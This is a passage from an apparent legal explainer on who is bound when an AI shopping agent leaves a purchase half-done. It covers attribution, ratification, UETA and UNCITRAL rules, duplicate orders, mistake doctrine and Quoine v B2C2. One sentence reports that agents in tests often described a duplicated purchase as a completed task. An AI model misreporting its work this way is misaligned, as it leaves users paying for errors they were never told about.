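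DeMott describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In the first, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company authorized its agent to hire singers for promotional recitals only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised them unconditional fees, which were standard in the music business. The singers had no reason to suspect the unusual limit, so the court held the company to the agent's promise. In the second, from 2006, a man with an e-mail address at a company's domain arranged to buy scrap railcars and paid with a check for about $115,757, which bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. The court observed that if an e-mail address were enough, even the night watchman could bind the company, so the address alone didn't make it reasonable to think that the man could commit it to such a purchase.

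A hotel that takes an ordinary booking at its usual price is closer to the singers. It cannot know about the $450 limit, and Maya gave the assistant her card. If the assistant had booked ten rooms for one traveller, the hotel would have had a reason to ask.

| What the assistant does | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the $620 flight | Yes | Yes |
| Orders again after checking and finding no ticket | Probably | Probably |
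| Orders again without checking | Doubtful | Probably |
| Books one room at $480 | No | Probably |
| Books ten rooms at $480 | No | Doubtful |

On the tool route, every row of this table is simply Maya's act.

But apparent authority is hard to apply to software. It depends on what the seller believed about someone acting for Maya, and a seller that thinks Maya clicked the button herself has no such belief. The doctrine is easier to apply when the seller knows it is dealing with an agent, for example because the order came through a checkout interface built for agents.

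The agency route has a worse problem when there is no authority of either kind. As Desai and Riedl point out, a human agent who exceeds his authority can become liable for the deal himself, so the hotel would normally have someone else to pursue. A program has no money, so if Maya weren't responsible for the ten rooms, the hotel would have to bear the loss or look for a claim against the agent's provider. That is a practical reason to prefer the tool route, at least as a starting point.

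### Keeping what the agent bought

A principal can also become responsible for an unauthorised purchase by accepting it afterwards, which is called ratification. According to the textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, ratification makes the principal liable even if the agent had no authority. Maya doesn't have to sign anything or say she approves. If she knew about the $480 room and slept in it, she could hardly refuse to pay on the grounds that she had set a limit of $450.

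Ratification is a particular risk in a half-completed transaction because the principal usually wants to keep parts of it. Under US law, a principal generally can't ratify only part of a single transaction, so one who keeps the benefit of a contract accepts its burdens too. But Maya's trip consists of several contracts, so she can keep some and object to others. Suppose she had a good argument that her agent wasn't authorised to buy the flight without a room. Taking the flight would lose her that argument against the airline, but it wouldn't mean she had accepted the second conference ticket.

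How the seller recorded the sale affects whether using one ticket ratifies the purchase of both. Maya's agent sent two orders, so using one ticket doesn't ratify the purchase of the other. If it had mistakenly sent one order for two tickets, using one would probably ratify the whole order, and she would owe $760. Giving the spare ticket to a colleague would ratify its purchase in either case.

Ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts. This protects Maya at first, because her agent may have told her only that the task was complete. The protection is unlikely to last if she ignores two confirmation e-mails. In the State Farm case, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit treated a party that knew enough to make a prudent person inquire as knowing whatever the inquiry would have revealed. That case concerned waiver, but the seller could make a similar argument about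 ratification. A firm would be more exposed than Maya, because the court also treated one part of the company as knowing what another part knew.

Staying silent becomes riskier once she has found the duplicate. If she waits until after the conference to object, the seller can no longer resell the ticket and can argue that she had decided to keep it. Her safest course is to object promptly and leave the spare ticket unused.

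Strictly, a principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, on her behalf, and a tool doesn't act on anyone's behalf. If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the order is already Maya's, so she has nothing to ratify. Keeping the ticket could still count against her if she later tried to cancel the purchase because of a mistake.

### What the statutes add

Legislators have mostly treated electronic agents as tools. UETA, the model law on online contracts, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without review by an individual. An AI agent that orders a ticket by itself seems to fit this definition easily. According to DeMott, UETA's official commentary calls an electronic agent a machine and the tool of the person who uses it.

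Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent and a human to form one. Maya therefore can't escape the second order just because no human on either side looked at it, although section 14 doesn't determine whose contract it is.

Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The seller may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. The record's effect then depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties. If Maya's wallet requires Face ID before each purchase, the seller would have good evidence that she approved the first order. The evidence for a retry sent under the same approval would be weaker, because the approval record would show one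 ticket at $380. The seller would have to argue that the retry was her act, whether or not she approved it, because it came from her tool.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound (15 USC 7001(h)). The Act removes the objection that software made the contract, but the seller still has to establish attribution under some other rule, usually one of state law.

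The most detailed rule comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one addresses the facts of Maya's case more directly than the American statutes do. Article 7 first attributes a system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. That procedure can be in the rules of a platform they both use. For example, a marketplace might provide that every order from a logged-in account is the account holder's. If they haven't agreed on one, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

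When one company supplies an agent and another person instructs it, it may not be obvious who the principal is. The test in UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the law is meant to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. The nature and purpose of the contract, trade usage and the parties' past practice may also matter.

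Most of these point to Maya. She set the agent to work, the ticket was for her, and buying it was the purpose of the task. Control is more evenly divided, because she chose the budget while the provider probably decided how the software handles a timeout. But article 7 attributes an action to the system's user rather than its operator, and the user doesn't have to be aware of each operation the system carries out, so the retry can count as Maya's even if she doesn't know what a retry is.

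Article 7 also bars a court from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which is the defence she would most naturally raise. UNCITRAL leaves unexpected outcomes to other rules, chiefly the law of mistake and an optional article 8. Article 8 can stop the other side from relying on an action it should have known was unexpected.

The two routes can also apply one after the other. If a travel manager at Maya's firm had used the agent to book her trip, article 7 might attribute the order to the manager as the user. Ordinary agency law would then determine whether the manager had authority to bind the firm. According to the guide, article 7 is not meant to displace that law.

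None of these rules clearly covers a copy that Maya's agent never sent, such as when a message system delivers one order twice. Her system sent the retry, but a copy that the seller's queue produced looks more like the seller's act. She would have a much better argument that the second order wasn't hers, if she could get the records to prove it.

### The dispute over agency law

Some scholars think the tool route is outdated. Kolt writes that AI agents "are not mere tools, but actors", because they plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. He accepts that they apparently can't be agents in law at present, and uses agency law mainly to find problems, such as what the agent must tell its user and how it should read an ambiguous instruction. Others he cites go further. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes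 to act against their instructions. Unlike a fax machine, Maya's agent has to interpret what she wants.

Critics reply that AI agents differ from human agents in ways that matter to agency law. Desai and Riedl point out that an agency relationship rests on consent, which software can't give. The law also deters misconduct by human agents with penalties such as lost pay, which don't deter software. Simon Chesterman, in a passage that Kolt quotes, adds that agency law is least helpful when an AI system goes beyond its user's control, because the law releases the principal from unauthorised acts and so presumes that the AI system itself bears some underlying responsibility.

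Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or believed, and software may have neither intentions nor beliefs. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). As Kolt summarises their argument, the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents or apply objective standards to what they do, and impose liability on that basis. A court could then apply the test for actual authority by asking what a reasonable person would have believed about the first order after a timeout with no lookup, rather than what Maya's agent believed. It might well find that a reasonable person would have checked. But an objective standard for the agent's conduct doesn't determine who should pay when the agent falls short of it.

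Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats through which programs exchange requests. An agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts its request, so the interface can enforce limits that a human agent could ignore. For instance, if each booking request included Maya's $450 limit, the hotel's system could refuse to sell her agent a $480 room. They also say that software can be made to inform its principal "with little room to disobey".

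The first half of this is persuasive, because a limit that the hotel can see would remove most of the uncertainty about apparent authority. But interfaces enforce only the limits built into them, and Trofimov and Novikov found that the standard labels for agents' tools have no field for an idempotency key. The claim about informing the principal looks too optimistic for current agents, since agents in Li's tests often reported a duplicated purchase as a completed task.

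For someone in Maya's position, the dispute matters less than its heat suggests. On either route she is responsible for the flight, and probably for the retry. The main disagreement is over purchases outside her instructions, where either the user who chose the software or the merchant who couldn't see the limit has to bear the risk, though both are innocent. The tool route puts it on the user. That seems right for one room at $480, since she could have picked a more reliable agent or required approval, while the hotel could have done nothing. It seems harsh for ten rooms. The agency route has the better test for that case, which is whether the merchant could reasonably believe that she wanted the purchase. A court on the tool route would have to reach that test through the law of mistake.

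### Attribution and liability

Even if the second order was Maya's act, she doesn't necessarily owe $380 for it. UNCITRAL describes attribution as linking a system's output to a person rather than to the system. Attribution is ordinarily a preliminary step, and other law determines its consequences.

In the two decided cases, attributing the act to the company was not enough to make it liable. The reinstatement notice was State Farm's own act, but the company had to pay because the court also found that it had waived its right to refuse. After attributing the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal still had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money.

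The ticket seller likewise has to show that Maya's second order became a contract. If it did, she may still have grounds to avoid it. If she has to pay, attribution doesn't prevent her from making a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

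## Which parts of an unfinished deal are already binding

The seller can hold Maya to the second ticket only if it can show that her side made an offer and that it accepted. Online shops send several messages that look like acceptances, but some are not. An agent that stops partway can therefore leave its principal bound to one seller but not another.

### From basket to delivery

A product page normally invites offers rather than making one. The buyer makes the offer by sending the order, and the seller then decides whether to accept it. If the page were an offer, a seller with 300 seats would owe a ticket to the 301st person who ordered one. In its draft consolidated text on electronic commerce, UNCITRAL (2026) keeps its existing rule that a proposal open to anyone who visits a site only invites offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. US courts generally treat advertisements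 the same way.

For goods, section 2-206 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) sets the default rule on acceptance. The UCC is a model statute whose sales rules every US state except Louisiana has adopted. Under Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *Offer and acceptance in formation of contract*, an order for prompt shipment invites the seller to accept either by promptly promising to ship or by promptly shipping. Flights, hotel rooms and conference places aren't goods, so judge-made contract law governs Maya's purchases instead. Similarly, under that law a seller can usually accept by promising or by performing.

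| Stage | Contract under the default US rules? | Contract if the terms postpone acceptance until dispatch? | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in basket | No | No | Settled |
| Order sent | No, only an offer | No | Settled |
| Receipt acknowledged | Not unless the message also accepts the order | No | Settled, but the wording may be disputed |
| Order accepted | Yes | Yes, but this happens only at dispatch | Settled |
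| Payment authorised | Usually not | No | Inference |
| Payment captured | Probably | Probably not | Inference |
| Goods sent or ticket issued | Yes | Yes | Settled |

The stages don't always come in this order. A shop often authorises the card, which means having the card issuer set the money aside, before it has decided whether it can fill the order. The shop takes the money later, in a step called capture. A shop that takes the money presumably thinks it has sold something, so capture is good evidence of acceptance, though the terms can provide otherwise.

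Section 2-206 applies unless the language or circumstances unambiguously indicate a different rule, and many merchants set one in their terms. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025), which cover its UK shop, the order is an offer and the confirmation e-mail only acknowledges it. Amazon accepts when it dispatches the product and sends an e-mail confirming dispatch. Until then, the buyer can generally cancel for free. Such terms mainly protect the merchant. Out-Law News reported that Amazon's UK shop cancelled orders for a pocket computer it had listed at the wrong price, arguing that it had not yet accepted them. But the terms also help a principal whose agent has ordered the same thing twice, if she notices before the parcel is dispatched. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) for its US shop, Amazon also generally doesn't charge the card until the order has entered the shipping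 process.

Maya benefits little from any such delay. An airline or ticket seller typically charges the card, issues the ticket and confirms the sale within seconds, so her agent had little time to cancel.

### When a message goes missing

Section 15 of UETA determines when an electronic record counts as sent or received. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Time and place of sending and receipt*, a properly addressed record in a usable format is sent once it enters a system outside the sender's control, and received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such records. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes version (2000) adds that a record counts as received even if no individual knows it has arrived. An electronic acknowledgement proves that a record arrived, but doesn't by itself prove that its content matches what the buyer sent.

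Under these rules, timeouts that looked identical to the agent have different legal effects. If Maya's first order was lost before reaching the seller, the seller never received an offer. If the order was waiting in the seller's queue, the seller had received an offer it could still accept, even though a lookup showed no order. A buyer can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so in a late commit, the agent has a short period in which it could legally cancel the first order before sending another. This is difficult in practice because a shop's cancellation page is unlikely to list an order that its system hasn't processed.

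It is harder to tell whether a contract exists when the seller's acknowledgement is lost. Under the old rule for letters, an acceptance takes effect when the seller posts it, even if it never arrives. Courts have been less willing to apply that rule to near-instant communication, and section 15 doesn't specify whether a contract forms when the acceptance is sent or when it is received. If the seller has issued the ticket and taken the money, a court would probably find that the seller accepted by performing, even if the e-mail was lost.

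The merchant's terms may determine when an order becomes binding. Under Ticketmaster's *Purchase Policy*, an order is confirmed when Ticketmaster sends the confirmation. A buyer who sees an error message after entering payment details has to check the account, and Ticketmaster disclaims liability for any loss caused by assuming the order failed. Under the terms of ESW (2022), which runs online checkouts for retailers, the contract forms only when the buyer receives the confirmation e-mail. If a confirmation were sent but never arrived, Maya would therefore be bound under terms like Ticketmaster's, but not under a literal reading of terms like ESW's.

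European law requires online sellers to acknowledge orders but doesn't make that acknowledgement an acceptance. Under article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000), an online seller must acknowledge a consumer's order electronically and without undue delay. The order and the acknowledgement count as received when the addressee can access them. The seller must also let the consumer find and correct input errors before placing the order, and article 10 requires it to explain in advance which steps conclude the contract. The duty to acknowledge doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by e-mail. The UK's version, *Placing of the order*, lets some sellers acknowledge an order by providing the service the buyer has paid for, so one act may both acknowledge and accept the order.

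Article 14 of the United Nations Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a 1996 template for national statutes, would suit an agent facing a timeout. It lets a sender make a message conditional on an acknowledgement, and the law then treats the message as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives. If Maya's agent had done this and the confirmation had been lost, the first order would not have counted and the retry would have been her only order. The rule would not help with a late commit, where the acknowledgement does eventually arrive. It also works only if the country has enacted it and the checkout lets the buyer add conditions, which ordinary checkouts don't. UNCITRAL now suggests that changes in business practice may have reduced the need for these provisions, though agents might be a reason to keep them.

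### Why one failed purchase doesn't cancel another

As the first section explained, Maya's contract with the airline doesn't depend on her finding a hotel room. This is settled law, and a different rule would be odd because the airline would be unknowingly insuring its passengers against full hotels.

Maya probably couldn't get out of paying for the flight by arguing that it has become pointless. Contract law sometimes releases a party when the contract can no longer serve its purpose. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms in London to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill, the procession didn't take place on the planned days, and the English Court of Appeal held that the man didn't have to pay the balance of the rent. But one of the judges contrasted this with hiring a cab to go to Epsom on the day of the Derby. If the race were called off, the passenger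 would still owe the fare, because the race wasn't the foundation of the contract with the cabman. Maya's flight is much closer to the cab. Her conference is also still going ahead, and the hotels may have been full before she bought anything.

**An express condition**, a term under which a duty arises only if some event happens, would release Maya. For example, someone might agree to buy a house provided that a bank grants the mortgage. Maya would have needed the airline to agree to a similar term, such as that she owed $620 only if she found a room by Friday. Telling her agent the same thing doesn't bind the airline, which never saw the instruction (conditions in an agent's mandate have a different effect, covered later). Airlines don't usually negotiate such terms at checkout, but a refundable fare has nearly the same effect and costs more.

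**A single indivisible contract** would also release Maya if an essential part of it failed. Courts look at what the parties agreed, including whether there was one seller or several, whether each item had its own price, and whether the parties would have made the deal for one part without the others. Maya's purchases clearly aren't a single contract, since she dealt with separate companies at separate prices. Using one checkout page doesn't settle the question either way, since a marketplace can show a single total for goods from three sellers while the buyer makes a contract with each.

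**European package travel law** can join contracts that would otherwise be separate, although the rules are changing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive (EU) 2015/2302* (2026) revises the definition of a package, which is a combination of at least two different types of travel service for the same trip. Separate contracts with each provider can form a package, for example if the traveller chooses all the services at one point of sale before agreeing to pay, or if the seller charges a total price. They also form a package if the first seller sends data identifying the traveller to a second through linked booking systems, and the traveller makes the second contract within 24 hours of the first confirmation. The organiser is responsible for the performance of every travel service in the package.

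The new directive abolishes the linked travel arrangement, which protects travellers less than a package does. Under the 2015 rules, a trader creates this arrangement by helping a traveller choose and pay for services separately during one visit, or by steering the traveller to a further purchase within 24 hours. The traveller then has some protection if that trader becomes insolvent, but each provider is responsible only for its own service. Under the new directive, a trader who invites a traveller to buy another type of travel service must warn them that the combination won't be a package. If the trader makes the invitation before the first purchase without giving the warning, and the traveller buys both at the same point of sale within 24 hours, the two services become a package.

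The directive has been in force since May 28, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The European Union discontinues linked travel arrangements* (2026), but it doesn't yet govern bookings. Member states have 28 months to write it into national law, and it binds businesses six months after that (European Commission, 2026), or from about March 2029. Until then, national laws based on the 2015 text apply, including their rules on linked travel arrangements.

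These rules probably wouldn't help Maya if she lived in Lisbon and had bought from European sellers, although what follows is inference. Her agent gave her details to each seller directly, so no seller passed them to the next. The agent's provider could well be the organiser if it sold travel inside its own app at one total price, but it is hard to call the agent a point of sale if it only visits other companies' shops. The flight and the conference ticket might conceivably form a package, because the ticket makes up 38% of their combined $1,000 price and the new threshold for "other tourist services" is 25%. But a professional conference is a doubtful tourist service. A work trip isn't automatically excluded, since the exclusion covers only travel bought under a general business-travel agreement. In any case, an organiser is responsible for the services in the package, and Maya's room wasn't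 one of them because nobody had agreed to provide it.

### When a seller fills only part of an order

A single contract can also be half-completed. Suppose Maya's firm has a stand at the conference, and its agent orders ten folding chairs from one shop at $40 each, but only six arrive.

Under the UCC's default rule, shipping the wrong goods still accepts the order, unless the seller promptly tells the buyer they are only an accommodation. A short shipment probably works the same way, so the shop has agreed to supply all ten chairs and is in breach for the missing four. Section 2-601 lets the firm reject everything, accept everything, or keep some and reject the rest, as long as it doesn't split a commercial unit such as a pair of shoes. If it keeps the six chairs, it owes $240 for them and may claim for any loss caused by the shortage. If it rejects all six, it owes nothing, although the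 seller can usually still send the rest if the delivery date hasn't passed.

The buyer has less freedom to reject goods or cancel under what Section 2-612 calls an installment contract, which requires or allows separate deliveries to be accepted separately. The buyer can reject a delivery only if the defect substantially impairs the value of that delivery and the seller can't fix it. It can cancel the whole contract only if the failure substantially impairs the value of the whole. Four chairs that arrive a day late, but before the conference, wouldn't justify cancelling. The firm would have a much stronger case if they were going to arrive after the conference.

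Amazon's UK terms lead to a different result, because each dispatch makes its own contract. If Amazon had sent six chairs and then found that it had no more, there would be a contract for six and none for the other four, so the firm couldn't claim that Amazon had broken a promise to supply ten. Under section 2-612, a contract can be an installment contract even if it has a clause calling each delivery a separate contract. It is unclear whether a US court would apply the same reasoning to a term that postpones acceptance, because Amazon's term prevents a contract from forming until dispatch, rather than dividing one that already exists.

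For services and tickets, the equivalent idea is the divisible contract, in which each part of the performance matches a part of the price. In the earlier example of the half-failed batch, the firm wanted four tickets at $380 each and the system issued two. If the seller had already confirmed all four, it owes the other two, and the firm owes $760 for the two it keeps. If the seller had confirmed nothing, issuing two tickets would be a counter-offer, because an acceptance traditionally must match the offer. The firm could accept that counter-offer by using the tickets. Either way, the firm can't expect to use two tickets for free just because it never got the other two. Even when a contract is indivisible, someone who keeps a useful part of the performance generally has to pay what that part is worth.

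### Whether two identical orders make two contracts

Maya wanted one ticket, but under contract law, whether she is bound depends mostly on what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, not on her private intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a farm owner wrote out an agreement to sell his farm on the back of a restaurant bill, then insisted he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had no reason to think it was a joke.

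For a duplicate message, the test is whether a reasonable seller would read it as a new order or as a repeat of the first. If it was plainly a repeat, Maya made one offer, the seller accepted it once, and she never owed the second $380. If it looked like a new order, the seller accepted a second offer, and Maya needs a way out of the second contract, such as the law of mistake.

The closest written rule is article 13(6) of the United Nations Model Law. It lets the recipient treat each message as separate unless one duplicates another and the recipient knew this, or should have known it by taking reasonable care or using an agreed procedure. Maya's case raises very nearly the same question. Unfortunately for her, UNCITRAL reports that few countries have enacted this provision, perhaps because it allocates risk between the parties as well as identifying the sender. A US court could find it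 persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

The seller's best argument is that people often buy twice on purpose. For example, someone buys a ticket, a colleague asks to come along, and the buyer places a second order with the same card. According to Ticketmaster's policy, "Only you may be aware of any problems" that occur during a purchase. A seller with such terms can add that it told buyers to check before assuming an order had failed.

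But the same policy weakens the argument. To enforce its ticket limits, Ticketmaster reserves the right to cancel orders that share a name, e-mail address, billing address or card number. Amazon's household-quantity limit likewise applies across multiple orders for the same product. A merchant that can link orders when a customer buys too many can presumably link them when a customer buys one twice in half a minute. Sellers also know that customers place duplicate orders. Eventbrite's *Organizing an event*, a help page for people who sell tickets through the company, lists "Duplicate order" as a reason for a refund. In *Ms. Pat fan faces an Eventbrite fee fiasco*, a buyer with unwanted duplicates was struggling to recover the $15 fee on each ticket. But a seller that offers refunds doesn't thereby concede that the second order was never a contract, since it may give money back simply to keep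 a customer.

The details of the two messages therefore matter a good deal. All of the following is inference from the objective test:

| What the seller receives | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Two orders with the same idempotency key, which the seller has promised to honour | One contract |
| One order that the seller's own queue processes twice | One contract |
| Two orders seconds apart, no key, both naming Maya as the attendee | Probably one |
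| Two orders seconds apart, no key, no attendee named | Uncertain, leaning towards two |
| Two orders with different keys, or naming different attendees | Probably two |

An idempotency key thus has a legal use that its designers probably didn't intend. If the seller's documentation promises to carry out only one order per key, the key looks like the "agreed procedure" in article 13(6), and a seller that ignored it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known the retry was a duplicate. But a new key on the retry labels the second order as a separate purchase. An agent that generates a new key after every crash, as the small model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot did, therefore creates evidence against its principal.

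Courts have decided few cases on automated sales and fewer still on AI agents, so it is not settled how they would judge what a reasonable seller would have understood when no human at the seller read either order. The most natural approach is to ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information in the seller's system. Courts could instead hold that a fully automated seller understands nothing and so can never be on notice, but that would reward sellers for removing the people who might have spotted the duplicate.

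### What binds Maya so far

| Item | Is there a contract? | Price | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Yes | $620 | Settled, once her agent's act counts as hers |
| One conference ticket | Yes | $380 | Settled, on the same assumption |
| The other conference ticket | Depends on what the seller should have understood | $380 | Inference |
| Hotel | No, because a search isn't an offer | $0 | Settled |

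So she is bound to at least $1,000 of the $1,380, and the missing room doesn't reduce that. Conference tickets usually carry the attendee's name. If both of hers carry her name, she has the stronger argument on the remaining $380, since one person has no use for two seats. If the seller asks for names only after the sale, the two orders look like she was bringing a colleague, and she will probably have to argue mistake.

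## When an error lets the principal out of the contract

If a court decides that Maya's second order made a second contract, she owes another $380 unless the law lets her avoid that contract because it resulted from an error. Most of the rules that might help her date from a time when the typical error was a person's typing mistake, and they fit poorly when the person's own software makes the mistake.

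### What section 10 of UETA covers

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when one party sends an electronic record to the other. The official comment, which accompanies the text in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002), gives an example of each. It is a change if a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's computer turns the number into 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 by accident.

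Section 10 has a separate rule for parties who have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one party followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the party that complied can avoid the effect of the faulty record. The rule applies whether a human or a machine caused the error, so it can cover mistakes by AI agents.

An idempotency key might count as a security procedure of this kind. Suppose the ticket seller had agreed to honour keys, Maya's agent sent the same key with both orders, and the seller's system ignored it. Maya could avoid the second order because her side followed the procedure and the seller's didn't. If her agent had left the key off, this rule wouldn't help her. A court would also have to accept that a duplicate is an error "in" a record, which isn't obvious when each order was accurate on its own.

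Section 10 also gives individuals a separate right to get out of a contract if they make an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shop's automated checkout, and that system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The right does not apply if the system showed a confirmation screen.

To use the right, the buyer must promptly tell the other party that there was an error and that she didn't intend to be bound. A complaint about a double charge might not be enough, because under the official comment she must expressly say she is seeking to avoid the order. She must also take reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party tells her to, and she must not have used it or received any benefit or value from it.

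The condition about benefits is strict. Having access to information counts as a benefit, even if the buyer sends it back. If a conference ticket unlocked recordings of last year's talks when it arrived, a buyer might lose the right to get out of the contract without watching any of them. She would also lose it if what she received changed in value before she had a chance to return it.

If neither rule applies, the effect of the error depends on other law, including the law of mistake, and on the parties' contract. The parties can agree to change the rule on security procedures, but not the individual's right or the fallback to other law. A seller therefore can't remove the right by declaring all sales final.

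### Whether the right covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent

Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a user can reverse a purchase if her own shopping agent gave her no means to prevent or correct an error, and that the agent's provider can't disclaim this right. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. Stern and Greenwood call the practical implications "largely untested" and ask whether any purchase by an agent would be final before its user had been able to review it, and how long that review could take.

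If they are right, Maya has a good case. The retry went out while she was busy with something else, so she had no opportunity to stop it, and she could return the spare ticket unused.

But the text of section 10 is hard to reconcile with this reading. The buyer has to notify "the other person", who received the faulty record and supplied whatever the buyer must now return. That person is the seller, so the electronic agent "of another person" seems to be the seller's system. The right would cover Maya's own agent only if "another person" meant the agent's provider, which received no order and sold her no ticket.

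The official comment is even less favourable to the principal, because it limits the right to human error. It classes an electronic agent's error as a "system error". Only the security-procedure rule or the general law of mistake can apply to such an error.

Maya's best reply would use the tool theory of attribution against the seller. If the law treats her agent's retry as her own act, then its error is arguably an error she made while dealing with the seller's checkout. But UETA treats every electronic agent as somebody's tool, so this argument would probably turn every system error into a human one. UETA's drafters distinguished between the two, so attributing an act to a person evidently doesn't make a machine's error hers.

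The purpose of the right also counts against Maya. The right is meant to give sellers a reason to build safeguards into their own systems. A seller can add a confirmation screen to its checkout, but it can't make Maya's agent show her that screen, so the wider reading would hold sellers responsible for software they don't control.

The Maine Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (1999) uses the phrase "the electronic agent of a person", while the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* has the usual "another person". A buyer in Maine can therefore argue that her own agent qualifies, but the individual must still have made the error. The narrow reading seems much stronger in both states, although an official comment doesn't bind a court.

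UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) has a similar rule for international trade that leaves less room for doubt. Article 14 covers only an "input error" by a natural person, typically a typing mistake, and the explanatory note expressly excludes errors by a computer. Like UETA, Article 14 applies only when the other party's automated system gave no opportunity to correct the error, and it requires quick notice. The buyer must not have received any "material" benefit.

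Article 14 also differs from UETA in letting the buyer withdraw only the part of the message that contains the error. Suppose an employee of Maya's firm orders four conference tickets and accidentally types 40 lunches instead of four. The firm can withdraw the lunches and keep the tickets. It can't insist on four lunches, because the article gives no right to correct an order. Article 14 also clearly extends the right to the firm the employee was acting for, while UETA gives it to "the individual".

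The Convention doesn't apply to purchases for personal, family or household purposes, and businesses can exclude article 14 by agreement. UNCITRAL considered whether to release people from messages their own systems had generated unexpectedly, but decided in 2005 to leave that question to the courts.

### Unilateral mistake

A unilateral mistake is an error by only one party to a contract. If every such mistake released the party who made it, contracts would be nearly worthless, so the law allows release only under narrow conditions.

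Stern and Greenwood summarise those in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential statement of US contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption on which the party made the contract, it must materially harm her, and she must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair. (The Restatement also allows avoidance if the other party's fault caused the mistake, which could help Maya if the seller's failing server caused the timeout.)

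Maya's belief that she had no ticket was probably a basic assumption, and it cost her $380. The risk condition is harder to meet. A contract can place the risk on the buyer, and terms like Ticketmaster's arguably do so by directing buyers to check their accounts after an error message. Under the Restatement, a party also bears the risk if she knows that she has limited knowledge of the facts but treats it as sufficient. Reordering after a timeout without checking reasonably fits that description. Maya didn't know about the timeout, but the seller would say that her software had detected it.

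Whether the seller should have known about the error depends on what it could see. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. They ask whether the French hotel should have known about the mistake if the reservation included a note about the Texas conference. A human receptionist might well have noticed, but it is less clear what a hotel "knows" when only its booking system processed the note.

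### *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) addresses that problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and itself placed about 98% of the market-making orders there (standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active). Its software priced these orders using data from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the software, which then lost access to that data and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine received no alert because the relevant notification was off.

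Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out. On April 19, because the market was so thin, Quoine's platform treated two traders who had borrowed ether as no longer having enough collateral. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the traders paid roughly 250 times the market price. In 13 trades, they bought about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin, which was more than they had in their accounts.

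Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the transfers. B2C2 sued and won at trial, then won on appeal by four votes to one. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so cancelling the trades breached its contract with B2C2. A statement on Quoine's website reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine hadn't given users enough notice to make that statement part of the contract.

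Quoine's main defence was that the traders' mistake invalidated the trades. The court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on a mistake by its customers. In Singapore, a mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

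The majority held that the traders had been mistaken about whether the platform would function properly, not about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as designed and arrived at a price. This distinction can be harsh. The court cited an English case in which a company settled a shipping claim using the wrong date for the end of a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood because the date wasn't one of its terms.

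The majority then considered what B2C2 had known, in case the mistake did count. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades while they were happening, and the software always gave the same output for the same input. The court therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

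The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The courts accepted that he had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. They also accepted that he hadn't thought in detail about how a trade at that price might happen. At 6:15 the next morning, he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the e-mail little weight because it showed only what he knew after the trades.

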